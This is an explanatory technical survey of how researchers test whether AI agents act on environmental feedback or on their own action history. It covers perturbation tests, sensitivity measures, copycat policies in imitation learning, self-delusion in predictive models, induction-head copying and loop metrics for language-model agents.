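# Testing whether AI agents rely on feedback or on their own action history

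## What it means for an agent to use feedback

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that acts, receives a response from its environment, and then acts again. For example, a game-playing program presses a button and receives the next frame, a robot controller moves an arm and receives new joint readings, and a language model calls a search tool and receives a page of results. Whatever the environment returns after an action is called an observation. Feedback is a broader term for any returned information that bears on whether an action worked, including observations, rewards and error messages.

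An agent can receive observations without using them. It may choose each action based on the latest observation, or it may mostly continue a sequence it has already begun. Both habits produce the same behaviour as long as every step has its expected result. To tell them apart, researchers use perturbations, which are deliberate changes to one part of the interaction, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes. They run such tests in reinforcement learning (where an agent learns from rewards), in imitation learning (where it learns to copy demonstrations), and on language-model agents that use tools.

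### The policy and the history

The usual notation comes from reinforcement learning. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the environments that researchers build for language-model agents, write the history at step t as

h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, …, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, o_t)

where o stands for an observation, a for an action and r for a reward. The policy is the rule that maps this history to the next action. It is written π(a_t | h_t), the probability of action a_t given the history h_t.

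The observations and rewards in h_t come from the environment, while the actions come from the agent and form its action history. The policy takes both as input, but the notation doesn't specify how much weight it gives to each. In a language-model agent, the history is a text transcript. The harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls, adds each call and its result to the transcript, which the model reads before it makes the next call.

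### Open loop and closed loop

Open-loop behaviour means acting out a sequence without adjusting it to new observations. Li and colleagues write it as π(a_t | o_0), since each action depends only on the first observation. They give the example of HuggingGPT, which plans all its tasks from the user's request before running any of them. Closed-loop behaviour means choosing each action based on the latest observation. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) illustrates the difference with a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. An open-loop planner has to score "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" as separate fixed plans, while a closed-loop planner can also score "enter, then take whichever passage is open", which may make the short route worth the risk.

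A toy example shows why we often can't tell from ordinary runs whether an agent relies on feedback or on its own action history. The agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. It has six turns, and on each turn it either steps right or waits. It scores 1 if it is in cell 5 after the last turn, and 0 otherwise. The right-hand end is open, so if the agent steps right from cell 5, it leaves the corridor and cannot return.

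Two agents attempt this. The position agent reads its cell number on every turn, steps right in cells 1 to 4, and waits in cell 5. The sequence agent ignores the cell number and always plays "right" four times, then waits, using a record of its own past actions to keep track.

Starting from cell 1, the position agent and the sequence agent make identical moves and both score 1, so more runs from cell 1 would not help tell them apart. If they start from cell 2 instead, the position agent steps right three times, waits, and scores 1 again. The sequence agent also reaches cell 5 on its third step, but then plays its fourth "right" and moves out of that cell.

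Random disturbances have a similar effect without a tester's help. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) used grid worlds in which the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. The score was roughly the number of different end states the agent could reach. With six steps in a small open grid, the open-loop agent scored 2.7 and the closed-loop agent 5.8. With 25 steps in a larger grid of four rooms, they scored 4.7 and 45.9.

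Closed-loop control does not always perform better. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained simulated robot arms to imitate an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations. On the two tasks where they made this comparison, policies that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely. Policies that read the state once and then carried out 25 actions, about half a second of movement, did far better. The reason is still unsettled. Such a policy cannot respond to anything within the half-second but may respond perfectly well at the next reading, so the timing of a perturbation matters when testing it.

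### When an agent needs its own past actions

Suppose the cell sensor fails after two turns. The position agent is now stuck, and the best it could do is count its steps, as the sequence agent always does. *Lights out* (2023) describes the same situation in a hallway where the lights go out. The agent's camera shows something unlike what it saw in training, but the right way to the other end has not changed.

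Partial observability, in which an observation leaves out part of the environment's state, is common. In WebArena, a test set of working websites, a web agent sees only the tab in focus or a limited part of the page. The standard formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) states that the best action in a POMDP may depend on the "entire history of actions and observations". If the environment were fully observable, the latest observation would be enough to choose the best action.

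*The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) gives two small examples. In one, an agent has to reach a cookie while an invisible force pulls it down, so that nine in ten attempts to move up fail. A button switches the force off, but the agent cannot see whether the force is on, so it has to remember pressing the button. In the other, the agent earns its reward only by performing three actions in the right order. Every state looks the same, so only the action history carries information. The paper also cites a 1994 result that the best policy using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy using the full history.

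A well-designed agent combines the two sources. One way is to keep a belief, which *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) defines as a probability distribution over the possible states that summarises all actions and observations so far. The agent updates it after each new action and observation. To put invented numbers on this, say that the agent's step count makes cell 4 90% likely and cell 5 10% likely, and that the sensor then reads 5. If the sensor picks the right one of these two cells 95% of the time, Bayes' rule raises the probability of cell 5 to

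(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

and the agent has reason to stop trusting its count. If the sensor is right only 60% of the time, the same reading raises cell 5 to just 0.14, and keeping to the count is sensible.

An agent can therefore rely on its past actions, and sometimes not react to an observation, without being at fault. A tester needs to know whether the agent still responds when a trustworthy observation contradicts what its history suggests.

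### Where a tester can intervene

A tester can change four things: the action that the environment executes, when or whether the agent receives the observation, the content of the observation or other outcome, and the written record of past actions. The table shows one change of each kind in the corridor, with both agents starting in cell 1.

| What the tester changes | In the corridor | Position agent | Sequence agent |
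|---|---|---|---|
| Action executed | The environment carries out the second "right" as "wait" | Takes one more step and ends in cell 5 | Ends in cell 4 |
| Timing or presence of the observation | Every reading arrives one turn late | Reads "4" while in cell 5 and steps out | Ends in cell 5 |
| Content of the observation | The sensor reads "5" in cell 3 | Stops in cell 3 | Ends in cell 5 |
| Record of past actions | An extra "right" appears in the record after turn two | Ends in cell 5 | Stops one step short, in cell 4 |

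The first row assumes that the sequence agent's record contains the action it chose, regardless of what the environment then did. The best-known test of this sort is sticky actions, where the environment sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one. Late or false readings ruin the performance of an agent that uses feedback but don't affect the sequence agent, so a drop in score does not prove that an agent ignores its observations and can even prove that it uses them.

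Robustness researchers divide the interaction in much the same way. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for testing reinforcement-learning agents, classifies disturbances by where they enter: the environment's dynamics, the observation, the action, the reward or cost, the timing, and the meaning of the scene (for example, a goal that has moved). *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) has separate modules that alter the state the agent sees, the reward it sees, and the action that reaches the environment. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) covers timing and presence, with settings that delay observations by a number of steps, drop parts of them at random, or freeze a part at its old value for a while.

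Chen and colleagues' list does not include the record of past actions. The policy in their formal model takes only the current state as input, so there is no record to edit. A language-model agent's input is largely a record, which makes the record an obvious target for editing. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) edits one of four inputs at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the description of the tools, or the "carried-over context", meaning earlier dialogue, summaries and retrieved memory.

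### Measuring the response

Take two histories, h and h′, that are the same in every entry except one. The agent's sensitivity to that entry is the distance between the two next-action distributions:

S(h, h′) = D( π(· | h), π(· | h′) )

A convenient choice for D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all actions. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common.

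In another example with invented numbers, a third corridor agent has three "rights" in its record and a sensor reading of 4. It steps right with probability 0.90 and waits with probability 0.10. If only the reading changes, to 5, the probabilities become 0.70 and 0.30, so the agent's sensitivity to the observation is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20. If the reading stays at 4 but the record shows four "rights", the probabilities become 0.25 and 0.75, so its sensitivity to the record is ½ × (0.65 + 0.65) = 0.65. This agent uses its sensor reading but relies much more on its record. The position agent would score 1 on the first change and 0 on the second.

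*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) blurred small patches of a game frame and measured how much the network's output changed, to map the regions that mattered to the agent. The size of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect. When Chen and colleagues blurred a robot policy's camera images, the blur altered only 13% of the image but cut performance to a third of its normal level. Changing the brightness altered the same frames about seven times as much and barely reduced performance.

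Testers often cannot read the probabilities of whole tool calls from a language model, so they have to sample instead. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* whether text that a judging model had marked as wasteful influenced what an agent did next. They deleted the marked passages from the agent's earlier reasoning and sampled 16 next turns from the original context and 16 from the edited one. They then compared the average distance between calls across the two groups with the average distance within each group, and used a permutation test to check whether the gap was larger than chance would produce.

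On a set of software-repair tasks, deleting the marked text changed the next action significantly in 3.0% of turns, and deleting all earlier reasoning did so in 25.0%. A test at the 5% level flags about one turn in twenty when nothing has changed, so the 3.0% is indistinguishable from noise at the level of individual turns. Pooled over all turns, the effect was detectable but tiny. On general tool-use tasks, the figures were 10.5% and 37.9%. These deletions were of reasoning, but the same procedure works for an observation or a past action. One weakness is that the distance compares the wording of calls, so two different commands that fetch the same file count as a change.

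Distance alone also doesn't measure direction, so an agent that reacts in the wrong way still gets a high value. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) uses a signed version. Its agents move files, some of which are locked, and background events announce that a file's lock has flipped without giving its new state. The researchers continued the same history in two branches, one with an extra announcement and one without. They scored the change in the agent's behaviour on a scale from −1 to 1, with positive scores when it followed the new state of the lock. The two small models they tested scored 0.07 and 0.11 when they acted without reasoning first. They scored 0.33 and 0.31 when they reasoned just before acting, although the announcement was equally visible in both conditions.

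Most published tests report a cruder measure, the change in task score. This is weaker evidence about what an agent uses, because either the score or the agent's choices can change without the other. Suppose the open end of the corridor is walled off and the position agent gets a false reading of 4 while it stands in cell 5. Its action changes from "wait" to "right", but it bumps into the wall and still scores 1. In the first row of the table, the sequence agent's score fell from 1 to 0 even though it made the same choices it would have made anyway.

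There is a theorem that links the two quantities, but only in one direction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, consider false observations that leave the environment itself untouched. They prove that the loss in expected return is at most

α × (the largest total variation distance between the action distributions for a true and a false observation)

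where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (the largest reward), and γ is the discount factor, the weight on future rewards. If the actions barely shift, the loss has to be small. A large shift implies nothing about the loss. The bound is also very loose: at the common setting γ = 0.99, α is nearly 20,000 times the largest reward, whereas the loss can never exceed 200 times that reward, so the bound only starts to constrain anything once the distance falls below about 0.01.

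An average can also stay the same when results on individual tasks change. When Zeng and colleagues deleted the marked text a quarter of the way through the software tasks and let the agent finish, it solved 81.7% of them, the same share as before, but three tasks had gone from solved to unsolved and three from unsolved to solved.

A score can fall for many reasons. Xu and colleagues list misreading the user's intent, failing to follow instructions, picking the wrong context, misusing a tool and failing to adapt to the current state. Two models they tested, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max, both scored 64.0 on unaltered tasks from a benchmark of professional office work. Under perturbation, the first dropped to 54.1 and the second to 36.4. That gap is large, even on only 25 tasks, but the scores don't show which decisions differed. To examine decisions, Xu and colleagues had to go back to the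 traces. They took 30 failed runs of another model and labelled what the agent did at its first visible error.

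## Why a trained model may follow its own past actions

The sequence agent in the corridor followed its own record because that was its rule. A trained policy can learn the same habit without anyone intending it. The three theoretical accounts of how this happens start from different assumptions, so they differ on when the habit should appear and what should remove it.

### Taking one's own action as evidence

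*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) considers a model that has learned to predict an expert's actions and then has to act in the expert's place. Its smallest example is a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Here θ is the box with the prize, a is the box opened and o is its contents.

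The model predicts the expert perfectly. When the expert opens box 1, the model infers that θ = 1 and predicts a prize with certainty. But suppose the model plays the game itself. It has no information about θ, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. Its record is now the same as if the expert had opened box 1, so it again predicts a prize with certainty, even though the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion, in which the model treats its own action as evidence about a fact it never observed.

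The model's error is to condition on its action when it should treat the action as an intervention. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a lawn sprinkler. If a farmer sees that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, the farmer can infer something about the season, because the season affects how long the sprinkler runs. The running time is no longer evidence about the season if the farmer set it by hand. The notation for setting a variable in this way is do(a). In the box game, p(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1, because the expert's choice depends on θ. The model chose without access to θ, so p(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) is still ½.

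After a frog, the two calculations cannot be compared in the original game, because an expert who never errs never finds one. A noisy version with invented numbers gets around this. The expert opens the better box 90% of the time. The better box contains a prize on 75% of openings and the other box on 25%, with the contents drawn afresh each time. The agent opens box 1 and finds a frog. Conditioning on the action gives

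p(θ = 1 | a = 1, o = frog) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.75

Treating the action as an intervention removes the factors 0.9 and 0.1, which describe how the expert chooses:

p(θ = 1 | do(a = 1), o = frog) = (0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.25

Finding a frog in box 1 is evidence against it being the better box. The second calculation correctly lowers the probability that box 1 is better from 0.5 to 0.25, but the first raises it. An agent that uses the first calculation and then imitates the expert opens box 1 again with probability 0.70, compared with 0.30 under the second. If it finds another frog there, the probability that box 1 is better becomes 0.90 under the first calculation and 0.10 under the second.

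The deluded agent does use its observation, but its own choice affects the odds more. Seeing the frog divides the odds on box 1 by three, while the agent's choice multiplies them by nine. If the boxes instead held prizes 95% and 5% of the time, seeing the frog would divide the odds by 19, the probability of box 1 would drop to 0.32, and the agent would probably switch. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect little harm where observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

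They also simulated a game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, while the expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Each time an agent that conditions on its own actions pulls an arm and gets nothing, it doubles the odds it assigns to that arm being the best, relative to any other arm. In one run of 20 pulls, the agent pulled a wrong arm 19 times, though only five of its pulls paid out. In another run it settled mostly on a different wrong arm, and in a third it found the best one. When the agent treated its actions as interventions, it pulled the best arm on at least four of the last five pulls in all three runs. These six runs are only an illustration, but they are consistent with the calculated odds.

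Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching to train an agent that makes the correct inference. The agent predicts the expert's next action and then samples an action of its own, which goes into its memory. The expert, which knows θ, reveals the action it would have taken at that point, and the agent's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that action. Predictions of observations get the ordinary loss, based on what the environment returned. Because the agent chose the actions in its memory without knowing θ, they carry no information about θ during training, and the agent learns not to treat them as evidence about θ.

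This requires an expert who is available throughout training, because a fixed set of recordings is not enough. Once the agent picks an action that differs from the recorded one, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with the agent's action may come from a game with a different θ, so adding more recordings of the same kind doesn't solve the problem.

Later work reduced the delusion without further help from an expert. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) trained a small Transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game. The other five varied, and only the experts knew them. The model learned that the lock opened once an expert had set the last switches, and it predicted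 the same after its own guesses. The researchers then trained it further on its own games, labelling each game a failure if it had not found the code. The delusion, measured as the divergence between the predicted and true chances of the lock opening (0 when the two agree), fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate hardly changed (16.3% before and 17.1% after), so the extra training mainly corrected its predictions about its guesses and did little to improve the guesses.

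Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's own text to its training data would only confirm its delusions, which seems to contradict this result. The failure labels probably explain the difference, since without them the model's wrong guesses look like further examples of expert play.

Many language-model assistants have been trained on their own outputs. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this may help partly by reducing such delusions, but they did not test full-scale language models. In principle, the Transformer design does not prevent a model from using feedback. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) prove in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* that a Transformer can approximate a wide class of learners that update on feedback, as closely as desired, over a fixed number of steps. In their experiments, the policy the Transformer learned depended on whether training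 rewarded final outcomes or single steps.

The delusion argument therefore predicts that an agent will persist after weak or ambiguous failures and change course after clear ones. The problem should be worst when the people who produced the training data relied on information the agent lacks. Testing is needed to find out how much of the problem remains in a given model after further training.

### When copying the last action is nearly right

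Imitation learning can produce the same habit even if the agent sees everything the expert saw. Suppose a driver chooses between "brake" and "go" and repeats the previous action on 95% of steps. A policy that always copies the driver's last action is then 95% accurate, but over 1,000 steps it misses all of the roughly 50 changes, which are the only steps where the traffic light matters. A second policy reads the light and is right 93% of the time, on changes as well as on other steps. It gets 46 or 47 of the 50 changes right, but its overall accuracy is lower than the first policy's.

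The usual training loss has a similar blind spot. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. A policy that ignores the road and gives the previous action a probability of 0.95 has a loss of

−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20

Guessing at random would give a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so copying alone removes 71% of the loss, and a researcher watching the loss would see rapid progress. A policy that read the light perfectly would reach a loss of 0. About three-quarters of the copier's remaining loss comes from the changes, so learning to read the light would still reduce the loss. Whether training produces a policy that does this depends on how hard the light is to recognise and how many examples of changes the data contains.

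Testing on new demonstrations doesn't expose the problem either. Each prediction still follows the expert's real previous action, so the copier is wrong for only one step each time the expert changes action. When the copier drives by itself, the previous action is its own. If it always takes its most probable action, it never changes, and its accuracy falls from 95% towards 50%, assuming that changes in either direction are equally common and depend only on the lights. If it samples from its probabilities, it switches about once every 20 steps, as the expert does, but at moments unrelated to the lights, so counting its switches would not reveal the problem.

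A policy that relies on its own past actions instead of feedback is called a copycat policy. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a broader problem, causal confusion, in which an expert's actions correlate with features of earlier states that did not cause those actions. The next section covers experiments on copycat policies.

One remedy is DAgger, a 2011 method in which the expert labels the correct action in situations that the learner itself reaches. If the learner keeps braking at a green light, the expert labels every step "go", so copying the learner's previous action is wrong every time. Counterfactual teaching also asks the expert for labels on the learner's own runs, but Ortega and colleagues point out that the labels serve a different purpose. A learner that could predict the expert exactly would gain little from DAgger, but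 it would still have the delusion. The delusion remains no matter how large the model is or how many recordings it has, because the recordings lack the necessary information.

If the shortcut argument is right, errors should cluster where the action changes, and hiding past actions from the policy may improve it. The problem should also shrink when consecutive actions are less alike. If the driver's actions were recorded only on every tenth step, copying the previous one would be about 67% accurate instead of 95%. Tool-using agents often make different calls from one turn to the next, so the incentive to copy may be weaker for them than for a driving policy that acts many times a second. This arithmetic doesn't show whether a particular policy learned the shortcut.

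### Copying in language models

A more direct reason to expect repetition in language models is that a sentence tends to become more probable once it has appeared in the text. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) repeated single sentences up to 100 times, fed them to a model with 750 million parameters, and tracked the probability of each word. On the second occurrence, more than 90% of the words were more probable than on the first. The probabilities kept rising with further repeats until they levelled off. They rose fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with. A model that always picks the most probable next word produces such sentences, so its own output is particularly prone to being repeated. In the human-written text used for training, only 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

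*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect in models with up to 65 billion parameters. In a 7-billion-parameter model, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1. Strings of random words also became highly probable after enough repeats, and the effect of shared words grew with model size. The paper traced the effect to ordinary text. In English Wikipedia, the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. Copying is therefore a sensible way to predict text, and it helps a model pick up the answer format from a few examples, but it can also override the input. After several examples answered "True", a 65-billion-parameter model classified a report of falling revenue as positive news.

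*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes a mechanism that would lead a model to follow its own past actions. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier positions in a text to the current one, and two of them can work together to copy. The first stores, at each position, which word came just before it. The second, called the induction head, finds an earlier position whose preceding word matches the current word and raises the probability of the word at that position. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, it makes "sat" more likely. The rule applies to any pair of words, including pairs the model has never seen together. It also applies whether or not the earlier continuation was a good one, so some other part of the network has to counteract the induction head if an agent is to avoid copying a failed action.

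The evidence that induction heads matter is stronger for small models. When Olsson and colleagues disabled these heads in small models, the models made much less use of earlier text. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. More recent work gives induction heads a narrower role. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes them from function-vector heads, which carry information about the task shown in a set of examples, though the two types are correlated. In the three models compared in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), disabling function-vector heads hurt learning from a few examples more than disabling induction heads did. In the two models that reused or added layers, however, induction heads became the more important type for predicting words late in a text. That could matter for agents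 with long transcripts, if it holds for the models they use.

Models can also copy meaning without copying the exact words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found a separate set of heads that copy whole words and their meanings. Disabling the word-for-word heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied exactly. An agent could therefore repeat a failed approach in new words, and a check for identical tool calls would miss it.

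Repetition can also have different causes. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave models of up to 6.9 billion parameters the openings of 16,000 ordinary sentences, and 82% of the continuations ended up repeating themselves. They then built a second set of prompts that already contained the repeated passage twice and so led to the same output. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, some attention heads contributed in both conditions and others in only one. The model was also far more confident at the start when the repetition had arisen by itself. A loop in a transcript therefore doesn't establish that induction heads produced it.

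Yan and colleagues' results suggest that larger models repeat themselves more, but *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that among models that write out long chains of reasoning, the larger ones tended to loop less. Both findings can hold, because a larger model may respond more strongly to repetition already in its context but start repeating itself less often. Size is not the only factor, since small models trained to imitate larger ones looped a lot even when the larger models rarely did. Sampling more randomly reduced the looping, but the reasoning was still much longer than necessary.

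Training can weaken the tendency. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained their model further on artificially repeated sentences and penalized it for assigning them high probability. The model then repeated itself much less and predicted ordinary text as well as before.

The copying argument predicts that each additional time an action appears in an agent's transcript, the agent becomes more likely to take it again, even if someone else put it there. A small experiment on speech supports this. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) inserted the word "purple" into the output of two spoken-dialogue models. The more often the word was inserted, the more often the models went on to say it.

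A tool-using agent's transcript differs from these texts because an observation follows every action. If the observation is new, the text before the next call no longer matches the text before the last one, which should make the agent less likely to copy its last call. If the same error message comes back each time, the match gets closer with every attempt. But the error message is also evidence that the call failed, and the theory doesn't predict whether the repetition or this evidence has more influence. Researchers can find out by editing the record of failed tool calls.

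## What records of ordinary runs show

Most agents leave a log of what they did and what the environment returned, and reading it takes much less work than running an experiment. Researchers have searched these logs for two signs that an agent relies on its own past actions. Its next action may be unusually easy to predict from its previous ones, or it may keep repeating an action that has already failed.

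### Early signs in driving

Some early hints came from policies that predicted demonstrations well but drove badly. Dequan Wang and colleagues trained two policies to imitate driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one with a record of the car's past positions and one without. The policy with the record predicted new demonstrations better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when it drove by itself, it needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

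As de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine argued in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), this gap is a symptom of causal confusion. Their example is a policy whose camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is in effect a record of the driver's last action rather than a reason to brake.

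They then reproduced the gap on purpose by adding the previous action to the policy's input in a simple car-control task, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small number on the screen. These policies either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward or never reached it. In Pong, the policy with the previous action predicted new demonstrations better than the ordinary policy but played worse.

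*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a failure that is easy to find in a log. Simulated cars would stop, at a red light for example, and then not start again. In the training data, a stopped car almost always stays stopped at the next moment, so the policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. The policy received only a camera image, a navigation command and the current speed, but the speed gave it much of the same information as a record of its past actions.

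They called this the inertia problem and counted a run as an example if the car stood still, with no throttle applied, for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of such runs grew as they increased the training data from 2 hours to 100. To reduce the problem, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed, which encouraged it to pick up visual cues such as traffic lights. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still stayed stopped.

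The 8-second rule measures only how long a car stands still, so it would also count a car that stopped because it wrongly detected an obstacle. How often a car stops also depends on chance in training. Codevilla and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in their random seed, and one stopped far more often, even when there was no threat.

### Predicting an action from earlier actions

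Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, measured the habit directly in six simulated robots, five that had to move forward and an arm that had to reach a target. The experts had learned by reinforcement learning with full information. The clones, trained to imitate them, received joint positions but not velocities or external forces. Each clone's input was its two latest observations, which were enough to estimate its speed roughly and to infer its previous action.

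Wen and colleagues recorded runs of each expert and each clone. For each one, they trained a separate small network to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone, then measured the network's squared error on unseen runs. The clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks. The prediction error for the clone was about 30% of that for the expert on the HalfCheetah robot and under 3% on the Humanoid robot. Where the gap in predictability was larger, the clone also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward, although this correlation is based on only six tasks.

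Some failures were visible. The two-legged robot Walker2d kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell over. Some HalfCheetah clones never moved from their resting position.

Predictable actions don't prove that a clone is copying its past actions. A clone trained to minimise squared error outputs an average of the expert's possible actions. If the expert's actions vary at random, the clone's will be smoother and easier to predict even if past actions have no influence on it. Failing to move can also make a clone's actions predictable. A robot at rest gets the same joint positions at every step, so a policy that responds only to joint positions will keep issuing the same command. A HalfCheetah that never starts moving could therefore be copying its past actions or responding to unchanging joint positions.

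The remedy that Wen and colleagues tried is better evidence, because it changes what information the clone can use. An encoder network turns the two observations into a set of features, e, and a decoder network F chooses the action from those features. A third network D, the adversary, tries to recover the previous action from e, and the encoder learns to make it fail. Removing everything about the previous action would go too far, since the next action often resembles it. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so the encoder has no reason to hide anything that the next action already reveals. The training objective is

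L(F(e), a_t) − α L(D(e, a_t), a_{t−1}) + λ × (a penalty on the information in e)

where L is the squared error and α and λ are weights. The encoder and decoder minimise this quantity, while the adversary maximises it by reducing its own error. The table gives the mean reward over five training runs.

| Robot | Clone, one observation | Clone, two observations | Two observations with the remedy | Expert |
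|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |

The remedy raised the reward in every task. In Walker2d, the reward more than doubled, from 592 to 1296, and the agent began to walk with both legs. But its error in predicting the expert's actions on test data rose by about two-thirds, so a researcher who judged the policies by that error would have picked the worse one.

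Information about the previous action was therefore probably harming the clones, but removing it may not explain the whole gain. The penalty on information, without the adversary, already raised Walker2d's reward to 962. The remedy also did not significantly improve results on tasks with camera images. In five of the six tasks, clones given two observations did better than clones given only one, and the difference on Humanoid is well within the noise, so a clone can rely too heavily on its past actions and still do better with a history than without one.

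Lower predictability isn't a goal in itself either. After the remedy, the Walker2d and Reacher robots acted less predictably than the expert but still scored much lower.

### Policies that depend too little on the past

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, applied a similar measurement to newer policies and found the opposite fault. They predicted each action from just the one before it and calculated

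predictability ratio = (prediction error for the expert) / (prediction error for the policy)

A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are easier to predict than the expert's, as in a copycat policy. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, policies that output a single best estimate of the action had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies, which refine random numbers step by step into a sequence of actions, had ratios far below 1. By this measure, their actions depended on the previous action 10 to 100 times less than the expert's did.

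This matters in tasks that need memory. In one, a robot arm must pick up a block, move it to the centre of the camera's view and then put it back exactly where it was. Torne and colleagues trained the policy to output its past actions as well as its future ones, so that it had to keep information about them. The ratio came close to 1 and success rates rose when the policy had to predict 16 past actions. Over six simulated tasks, the average improvement on diffusion policies without this training was over 60%.

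Predicting past actions may not be the whole explanation. Torne and colleagues had also trained the image-processing part of the network on short histories and then frozen it, which they presented as a way to save computation. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) later tested freezing and past-action prediction separately and found that freezing contributed to success, either alone or together with past-action prediction. The policies in the later study all predicted past actions but didn't always benefit from longer histories. The study used a different network design, so it is not an exact replication.

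A diffusion policy may also have a low ratio even if it makes full use of its history, because it draws new random numbers each time it plans, which may make its actions vary more from step to step. A high ratio did not predict worse performance in these experiments either. Adding history clearly lowered the performance of the diffusion policies but not of the single-estimate policies, although the single-estimate policies had the high ratio expected of a copycat.

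Researchers are also still working on the older fault. *GABRIL* (2025), for instance, uses records of where people look to steer imitation-trained policies away from irrelevant parts of the image.

### Loops in language-model agents

A tool call is usually text, so averaging squared errors makes little sense for language-model agents. Researchers count repeats instead. A loop is a repeat of an earlier tool call with the same arguments that returns the same observation. *TIDE* (2026), a set of measures for agents' runs, counts a related pattern in terms of the environment's state. A cycle is a stretch of actions that leaves a state and returns to it without passing through any other state twice, and a single action that changes nothing is also a cycle. If a cycle directly follows an identical one, its actions count as loop actions:

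Loop Ratio = (number of loop actions) / (total number of actions)

Suppose an agent tries a locked drawer five times in a row and then takes five useful actions. The first attempt is a cycle, and the four repeats are loop actions, so the Loop Ratio is 4/10, or 40%.

*TIDE* compared 17 models on five sets of tasks, including FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid with holes in it, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Mistral-7B-Instruct had a Loop Ratio of 63.3% on FrozenLake, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 never exceeded 0.2% on any set. Larger models in a family usually looped less, but on FrozenLake the Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had a ratio of 37.7%, compared with 32.0% for the one with 4 billion.

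Models chose actions with less randomness inside loops than outside them, which *TIDE* attributes to overconfidence. The copying account also predicts this, since each repeat makes the next more probable. But an agent that correctly waits for a slow job would be just as certain of its next action.

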